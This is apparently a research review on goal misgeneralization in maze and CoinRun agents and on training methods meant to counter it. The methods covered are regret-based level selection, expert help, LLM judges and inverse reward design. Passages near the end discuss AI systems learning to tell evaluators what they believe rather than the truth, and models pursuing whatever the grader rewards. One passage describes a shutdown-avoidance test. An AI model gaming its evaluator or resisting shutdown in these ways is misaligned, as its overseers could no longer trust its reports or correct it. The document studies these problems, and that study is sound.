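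*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on image classifiers. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the correct class perfectly. The test images mixed these features, for example by giving an object the colour of one class and the shape of another. Three very different kinds of network all classified these images by colour almost every time. The paper also found that the features networks relied on tended to have shorter descriptions, and that solutions based on them took up far more of the parameter space.

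A feature can be simple to describe but hard to see, like a yellow line that shrinks to a single pixel. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the right answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call *availability*. A network may rely on a more available feature even if it is less reliable. This would fit the corner mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it still went to the corner even when 1% of its training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also links networks' feature preferences to a measure of availability. But the researchers identified those preferences from trained networks' predictions, so availability explains them only after the fact.

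Frequent reward could also favour a proxy, such as the keys that agents collect on the way to chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Earlier training could matter because an agent may keep using what has already worked. A commenter on the forum post suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how simple those things are. The outcome could also depend partly on chance, since each training run starts with different random parameters and uses different levels.

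### The yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding runs where they had to cross the red line to get to it. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

Some of this preference comes from the shrinking of the images, which hid the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Suppose that an agent goes to whichever object it can see and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. It would reach the gem in

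$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.8-0.5}{2}=65\%$$

of runs without any preference for colour over shape. That is well short of 89%, so visibility in the test mazes probably isn't the whole explanation. It may also have influenced what the agent learned in training. When the objects were visible, they often covered only one to four pixels, and a single yellow pixel has a colour but no recognisable shape.

The result fits both the simplicity and availability explanations. It cannot show whether frequent reward matters, because "yellow" and "line" earned the same reward at the same moment throughout training.

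### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the maze small enough that they could repeat the experiment many times. The mazes were 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, and the objects had pure colours and visible shapes. Training took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. For most versions of the task, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and its training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

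They also found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

With the original textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line. If agents simply cared more about colour than shape, this change should have made little difference, since neither line is yellow.

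The explanation is that the agent receives its picture as separate red, green and blue grids. On a black background, a red line shows up only in the red grid and a green line only in the green grid, while yellow objects show up in both. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects, and the line looks exactly like its training target in that grid. An apparent preference for colour can therefore turn into a preference for shape when the line changes colour.

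Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring a green line and preferring a red one, although many had no strong preference. Those that most preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which was less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

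The colour channel an agent relied on explained much of its choice, and on black backgrounds the random seed largely determined which channel that was. Textured backgrounds seem to have biased the outcome because their colours are unevenly spread across the three channels.

Random seeds also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing this behavior.

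One result remains unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line against a black background to agree about what to pursue, because the line appears in only one grid. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. In other tests, agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue ones, perhaps mistaking them for walls. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, since it also appears in the green grid.

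### 298 agents and 12 coloured shapes

Brown and Young studied how an agent's whole training history affects its goals. Their training goals were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in red, blue or black. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave 96 more. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in at least one stage, for a total of 298. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

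Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training gave agents no reason to rank objects consistently, but they mostly did. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would have no consistent ranking. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct.

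Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. In the researchers' fitted model, the strength of each training feature was:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Agents did not always follow shape over colour, since red and blue were both stronger features than the diamond. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black was the weakest feature, which lowers the average for colour, but the walls were also black. An agent that headed for anything black would often have run into a wall, so black was a less reliable guide to the goal than red or blue.

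Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Without distractors, the second stage contained only the new goal, so the agent never lost reward for valuing blue objects or diamonds, and training gave it no incentive to drop those preferences.

When the first and second goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by looking for red, so it made few mistakes that would have taught it about crosses. In some runs like this, the reward did not drop when the goal changed.

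### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten *latent variables*, which are hidden numbers that the model infers from behaviour. They determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its two features. If objects *a* and *b* have values *v*ₐ and *v*_b, the probability that the agent reaches *a* first is

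$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

The 1 represents reaching neither object. If an object has a negative value, the agent is more likely to leave it alone than to pursue it when it is the only object present.

Training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. The constant τ allows for agents that don't always succeed, and a larger τ means a less effective agent. If *u* is the list of feature values and φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the goal's features, a full stage of training without a distractor changes the values to approximately

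$$u_{\text{new}}=u+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot u}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\,K\phi$$

Here φ·*u* is the goal's value before the stage, so the numerator is how far that value falls short of the required one. The table *K* contains feature strengths, like those listed above, and shows how training on one feature affects the others. Brown and Young call this step a *projection* because it is the smallest change to the latent variables that brings the goal to the required value.

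In a made-up example, red has a strength of 1, cross 4 and diamond 1, there are no effects between features, and 1/τ is 2. The agent has already trained on a red diamond, so red and diamond are worth 1 each. It now trains on a red cross, which is worth 1 + 0 = 1, or 1 short of 2. The formula divides this shortfall in proportion to the strengths of red and cross, so red gains 1/5 and cross gains 4/5.

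| Feature | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The example reproduces the pattern in the experiments. The diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross gains half as much as it would have without the earlier training. If black is worth 0, an agent trained in both stages would reach a black diamond in 46% of runs, a black cross in 37%, and neither in the rest. An agent trained only on the red cross would reach the black diamond in 14% of runs and the black cross in 71%.

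The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was correct for 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that used both stages and ignored their order was correct for 87.1%. Reversing the order of two goals that share a feature can change the result noticeably, but across all the agents, the order of the goals mattered much less than which goals the agent had trained on.

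A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than random guessing.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. A preference in a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, could therefore be an accident of its seed, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show. Averages over many training histories are more reliable, and Brown and Young argue that similar histories partly make up for the missing repetitions. They also used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. The model adds separate values for colour and shape, which suits these objects but would fail for an agent that pursued red crosses but no other red objects or crosses.

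### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agents seemed to prefer colour, whereas Brown and Young's usually preferred shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the kind of network they used, a *convolutional network*, which scans an image with small filters. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether such a network would match an unfamiliar object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The network chose the shape match in 68% of trials with one set of photographs and 97% with another.

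This explanation seems incomplete. Ritter and colleagues' network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which cars of every colour share a label, so shape was probably a more reliable guide to the label than colour. One of the three networks Scimeca and colleagues tested was also convolutional, but it relied more on colour when both features were equally reliable. Langosco and colleagues' agents used convolutional networks too.

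| Study | Training | How objects appeared | What the networks preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward in mazes | Often 1 to 4 pixels, sometimes invisible | Colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Reward in mazes | About 13 pixels wide | Depended on colour channel and seed |
| Brown and Young | Reward in mazes | 16 pixels wide | Usually shape |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Labelled drawings | Anywhere on a black background | Colour |
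| Ritter and colleagues | Labelled photographs | Varied photographs | Shape |

The way the objects were drawn could explain much of the difference. Langosco and colleagues' mazes ranged from 3 to 25 squares a side, so the line appeared at very different sizes while its colour stayed the same. Shape was about as easy to recognise as it could be in Brown and Young's work, where every cross had the same size and position within its cell. Their network's first filters move four pixels at a time and the cells are 16 pixels wide, so those filters responded to a cross in the same way in every cell.

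The choice of colours also matters. Yellow occupies two colour channels, so an agent could fail to detect a red line or a green one, depending on which channel it used. The background determines which objects look alike in a given channel. On a white floor, red, blue and black crosses all look like the same dark cross in the green channel, which would encourage an agent to treat them alike. On a black floor, red and blue crosses appear in different channels.

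The choice of shapes matters too, since Brown and Young's agents learned crosses much more easily than diamonds. The networks also differed in design and length of training, and no study has varied these one at a time. A useful experiment would train one kind of network on both sets of objects, with the same floor and the same object sizes. Until someone does this, a designer can't assume an agent will prefer either colour or shape in a new game.

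### Language models in games

There is little comparable work on language models or models that also process images. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, put language models in text versions of gridworlds. None of them trains a model on a goal that two descriptions fit equally well and then tests it where those descriptions differ, as the yellow gem test does.

The models in these studies already associate symbols and objects with particular goals. Arghal and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their model picked up keys it didn't need, since keys usually mean progress in games. The model got its goal from the prompt rather than from reward, so the study shows a possible effect of earlier training but not how a model learns a new goal. The model had no detectable preference for particular directions or places. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated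 or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal.

An existing association can also make a model look safer than it is. One of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks has a tile marked "I" that may shut the agent down on its way to the goal. The hidden score penalises agents that avoid being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.3, close to the maximum, because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

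Çağatan and Zhao's training runs provide some evidence about how chance affects which goal an agent learns. In the island level, where smaller models learned to walk into the water, one 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, but not consistently across the three random seeds. But the models that chose the water also earned low reward in training, so they failed to learn the task rather than learning one of two goals that fit it equally well.

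The effects of early training do not always persist in language models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI systems that behave badly. This made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training on reasoning. Brown and Young's agents kept their early goals, possibly because their second stage was narrow and gave them no reason to change, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in so many ways. OpenAI has also tested whether language models pursue whatever their grader rewards instead of what their designers intended, and it compares this behavior to that of the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right.

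## Training methods that favour the target over the proxy

Designers can choose the levels an agent trains in, though they have little say in which colour channel it comes to rely on. If they know the proxy, they can add levels that distinguish it from the target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that don't require this knowledge. In these methods, a program searches for levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score, and the agent then trains in those levels.

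### Training against the worst mix of levels

The shortfall is called *expected regret*. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

The regret for a mix of levels Λ is the average over the levels in the mix. A program called the *adversary* chooses the mix with the highest regret for the current policy, and training looks for the policy that does best against its own worst mix:

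$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is *minimax expected regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951.

When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze. If the cheese is 20 steps away elsewhere in the maze, the best possible return is 0.98 and the mouse gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. The adversary therefore fills the mix with mazes that have the cheese away from the corner, without needing to be told that the corner is the proxy, and a mouse that goes to the corner now gets almost no reward. If the mouse learns to fetch the cheese from most places but not all, the adversary switches to mazes with the cheese in the places it still misses.

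Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers training that stops near the best policy. If the policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then in any deployment mix

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

The proof uses the theorem's assumption that the policy sees the whole level. This means a single policy can act optimally in every level and have zero regret on any mix of levels. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret on that mix is also at most ε.

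Unlike in Theorem 1, the share of distinguishing levels in the original training mix doesn't matter. A mouse that ignores the cheese in only a few mazes loses little in ordinary training, but an adversary can choose just those mazes, where it loses at least 0.88.

If the adversary is imperfect and finds a mix whose regret is only within η of the worst, the bound weakens to ε + η. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two doors, so every policy must guess and has some regret. Once the mouse's regret in all other mazes is below that unavoidable amount, improving in them doesn't improve the objective, even if the mouse still goes to the corner in some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of the rule, similar to one Michael Beukman and colleagues published in 2024, could fix this.

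In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy has zero return and zero regret. An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return would choose these mazes, which teach the mouse nothing, while one that picks levels with high regret avoids them. In the experiments, agents trained on levels chosen for the lowest return did not become capable in any kind of level.

### Replaying and editing levels

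No program can search every possible mix, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing approximations. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels and works in cycles:

1. In about two-thirds of the cycles, it generates new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the current policy in them and estimates the regret. The policy does not learn from these runs.
2. It puts the levels with the highest estimated regret into the store, replacing those with lower estimates.
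3. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the store, trains the policy in them and updates their regret estimates.

The second method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), adds a step after each training cycle. It makes 12 small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, then estimates the regret in the edited levels and stores those with high estimates. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could turn one distinguishing maze into many similar ones but couldn't create a distinguishing maze from one with the cheese in the corner.

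Both methods need to know the best possible return in a level, which is usually unavailable. The practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved there:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The last term is the current policy's average return in that level. The second estimator replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a program can calculate exactly in these small gridworlds.

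The practical estimator can miss the failure it is supposed to find. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.98. The mouse has to reach the cheese by chance at least once before the estimator identifies the maze as worth replaying.

### When the search works

The researchers trained agents with each method and tested them on distinguishing levels. The table shows the smallest share of distinguishing levels in the original mix at which they report that training largely avoided the proxy. The smallest nonzero share they tried was 0.001%.

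| Environment | Ordinary training | Regret-based training, practical estimator | ACCEL, exact best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Less than 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than ordinary training | 0.001% |

In most cases, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. But it had to come across one first, so the methods also failed more often as these levels became rarer. Replay with the practical estimator was generally the least robust combination.

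In keys and chests, the results depend heavily on how regret is estimated. An agent can fairly easily open several chests by accident in a maze with ten chests, but not in one with three. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one, and its average return is 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the practical estimator gives a regret of 0.2 (1 − 0.8), while the true regret is 2.2 (3 − 0.8). The adversary then passes over the mazes with surplus keys, which are the ones that would correct the agent. This affected ACCEL more than simple replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom in building up its store of mazes, so the biased estimates had more influence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return.

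The results also depended on how ACCEL edited mazes. When an edit could place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing mazes and prevented the failure, even if the original mix had none. Another version put the cheese in the corner of edited mazes as often as in the original mix. It did worse than the main version because the edited copy of a distinguishing maze usually had its cheese back in the corner, and so no longer separated the target from the proxy.

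The success with no distinguishing levels in the original mix is less surprising than it sounds, because someone had chosen to let the program change the cheese's position. If that person had also let the position vary in ordinary training, the mouse would have had plenty of distinguishing mazes there too. The search is more useful when a generator has hundreds of settings and nobody knows which of them hides a proxy. It roughly doubled the training time in the corner maze, from 40 to 80 minutes on one GPU, because the program has to run the agent in many levels that are never used for training.

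### Asking an expert

Sometimes designers can't generate or score levels that distinguish the target from the proxy. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* argues that classifiers always need some information beyond the labelled training data to avoid misleading correlations. The same should hold for an agent that has seen only corner mazes, so the source of that extra information matters.

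Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for a move during the test. The expert was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The researchers first tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as whether the probability of its most likely move was unusually low. They used the training levels to set the threshold for asking. For example, the agent asked for help if that probability fell in the lowest 20% of values from those levels, and it asked on about 20% of steps.

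In 1,000 test levels, all five measures did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But asking for help at random moments worked significantly better. The agent's own requests came mostly at the far right wall, usually after it had passed the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so the expert had a chance to steer the agent towards the coin earlier.

Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on pictures from the training levels, hoping it would react to a coin in the middle. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw picture, where the coin covers very few pixels. Even so, it only performed as well as random requests, and they found no link between its requests and the coin.

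The two controllers trained directly on test levels did much better than all these methods, and even better than the expert playing alone. Good timing would therefore have helped a great deal, but the controllers learned it from levels that designers wouldn't normally have. The agent also never learned from the expert's moves, so it would need the same help in the next level.

### Describing the goal in words

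A description of the goal can give an agent information that the reward doesn't. A reward of 10 at the end of every training level is consistent with both getting the coin and running to the right wall, but the description "Get the coin" rules out the wall as the goal for anyone who knows what a coin is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis in which Giulio Starace investigated whether agents that receive such descriptions are more likely to learn the intended goal.

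An instruction helps only if the agent can interpret its words. If the agent receives "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the far right, it can learn that the phrase means "run right". Similarly, when the target was the only striped ladder, an agent told to "pick the pink striped ladder" could find it without learning what "pink" means. To connect "coin" with coins, the agent needs other tasks that use the word in different places, or a language model that can already interpret it.

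Even then, understanding the words may not be enough to achieve the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a language model to complete laps in the boat race, it did less than half as well as one that inferred the goal itself.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also supply the judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to correct a mouse that had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They paused training after 50 million steps and gave the model text versions of some of the mouse's runs. In 80% of queries, its output identified the possibility that the mouse had learned to seek the location instead of the cheese.

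The researchers then recorded 158 of the mouse's runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 Turbo compare about 1,800 pairs of runs. They asked about each pair in both orders because GPT-4 Turbo tended to favour whichever run came second. They trained a reward model on its answers and used it to reward the mouse for its last 25 million training steps. The mouse took those steps in the original mazes and never trained in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

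They repeated this with ten sizes of the region where the cheese was placed during training. In new mazes, the corrected mouse did better than an ordinary one for seven of the sizes and about equally well for the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the exact corner, because a mouse that went to the corner always found the cheese and neither reward could teach it otherwise. In small regions, mixing the learned reward equally with the original one also removed the benefit.

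Nait El Barj and Sautory emphasise that GPT-4 Turbo could judge runs without being able to do the task. It correctly recognised whether a run reached the cheese in 77% of cases but solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and every maze it solved needed three moves or fewer. Half of the test runs reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored 50%, which makes the 77% less impressive. Nait El Barj and Sautory also seem to have trained only one mouse of each kind for each region size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

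GPT-4 Turbo is an old model. Newer ones, such as the one Arghal and colleagues tested, handle small grids much better. A better judge would reduce the errors in the learned reward, but at size 1 the mouse would still have to train in different mazes.

### ACE and one bit of human choice

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to get the missing information in *CoinRun* mostly from unscored test levels. Their agent uses the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. After normal CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by running right. It recorded images from the first 50 steps of each level but received no reward.

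ACE compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. The researchers tried two ways of using them. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. In the second, a person would look at one high-scoring picture for each function and choose the one that showed success. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

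Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents in 50,000 levels. The last column uses the formula from the invisible-coin test, with an agent that only moves and jumps right as the baseline.

| Agent | Reached the coin | Share of the baseline's misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right | 55.50% | |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% | 36% |

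The researchers' claim that ACE solves the CoinRun challenge seems too strong, because the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those levels may have been difficult, but without the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, it is hard to tell how much better ACE could have done. Part of ACE's gain may also come from extra practice in the new levels, since the ordinary agent had none.

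They also say that the agent used no new reward information. That is true of the prudent version, but a person who chooses between "coin" and "right-hand end" supplies a very small amount of information that the training levels lacked. Producing two candidates that differ in the right way is harder, and other researchers can't examine how ACE does this because the algorithm is proprietary.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

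*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different fault, in which the reward function is wrong in situations its designers didn't think of. In the paper's gridworld, Lavaland, a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward for maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The test maps also contain lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

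Their method assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training maps, and works out which true rewards would make that choice sensible. A reward function here is a list of weights *w* on features of the terrain. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows the written reward *w̃* in the training map *M̃*. Then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

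*P*(*w*) is how plausible the weights *w* were beforehand, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. *Z̃*(*w*) corrects for how highly *w* would rate the behaviour produced by the other rewards the designer could have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. Changing the lava weight in *w* therefore doesn't change the numerator or the denominator of the fraction. The robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even though the written reward gives lava a definite value.

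It then plans cautiously. It samples several possible lists of weights *w*ᵢ and chooses the path ξ that looks best when every square counts at its worst sampled value:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

If the sampled weights for lava range from −10 to 10, each lava square counts as −10 and the robot goes round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried applying the worst case once to the whole path instead of to each square, but this was less reliable with their approximate calculations. The follow-up paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes both options and also discusses comparing each state to a reference point.

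In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as a target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. When the designer's reward used those numbers directly, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier often labelled some of the lava as a target, which misled a robot that took the reward literally. The cautious robot did worse because it inferred from the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be about the original numbers.

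A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions to tell good unfamiliar things from bad ones. Their method also requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the features, and the robot has to solve a full planning problem during inference, which limits the size of the environment.

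In the corner maze, the method would discard correct information. The designers wrote a reward for reaching the cheese, but a reward for reaching the corner leads to the same behaviour in every training maze, so the method treats the two as equally good explanations. When the cheese is elsewhere, each location is rewarded under only one of the two functions. If the method takes the worst case for each square separately, neither location is worth visiting. If it takes the worst case over the whole path, the mouse should visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. The detour to the corner is sensible if the written reward is doubtful, but it wastes time if that reward is correct.

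### When the reward is wrong in distinguishing levels

Minimax expected regret depends on the reward being correct in the levels that the adversary seeks out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption holds in their gridworlds because the code checks whether the mouse is on the cheese.

The search could make things worse if the reward is learned. Suppose designers fit a reward function to clips from corner mazes, and it ends up rewarding the corner. Under that function, a mouse that goes to the corner has no regret in any maze, so the adversary would not correct it. The adversary would instead pick mazes that train a cheese-seeking mouse to go to the corner. It would also favour mazes where the reward function has errors. If the function mistakenly gives 50 for standing in some spot, a maze with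 that spot has a regret of up to 50, and the adversary will choose it over mazes where the mouse misses cheese worth 10.

Other methods instead assume that a judge can recognise the intended goal. Trinh and colleagues rely on an expert's moves, Nait El Barj and Sautory on GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, and Armstrong and colleagues on a person's choice between two pictures. In each case, the agent can learn that goal only as far as the judge recognises it.

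Better judgement in training doesn't fully solve this, because the judge's verdict can itself become the proxy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its evaluators can't check. In one example, the system predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer labels every training example correctly. The system could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Either would earn full reward in training, but the two predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

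Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it behaves optimally for its objective under every change to its environment, and an *evaluation simulator* if it always gives the answer the evaluator believes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method doesn't favour some of the systems that are robustly capable on the training data over others.

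The second result is a special case of a more general one that also applies to the mouse. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

Designers can teach the mouse that the corner is the wrong goal by moving the cheese and rewarding the mouse for reaching it. This doesn't work when the proxy is the evaluator's judgement, because the rewards follow that judgement. Suppose a person watches the mouse on a screen and gives the rewards, and some mazes contain wax cheese that looks real on the screen. "Reach cheese" and "reach what the person takes for cheese" differ only in the mazes where the person is fooled, and in those mazes the person rewards the mouse for reaching the wax. An adversary that measures regret by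 the person's rewards can't help, because a mouse that perfectly matches the person's judgement has no regret in any maze. Designers would need a better check, such as code that reads the true state of the maze.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes a correct reward in every level that the adversary can choose. It also doesn't show that agents will usually learn to match their evaluators. If training favours neither of two goals that fit equally well, it follows almost immediately that it may produce either. Real training does favour some goals over others, as the experiments with colours and shapes show, but nobody knows whether it would favour the truth or the evaluator's opinion. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers training methods that depend only on a system's behaviour. They suggest using interpretability methods to base some of the feedback on what happens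 inside the network.
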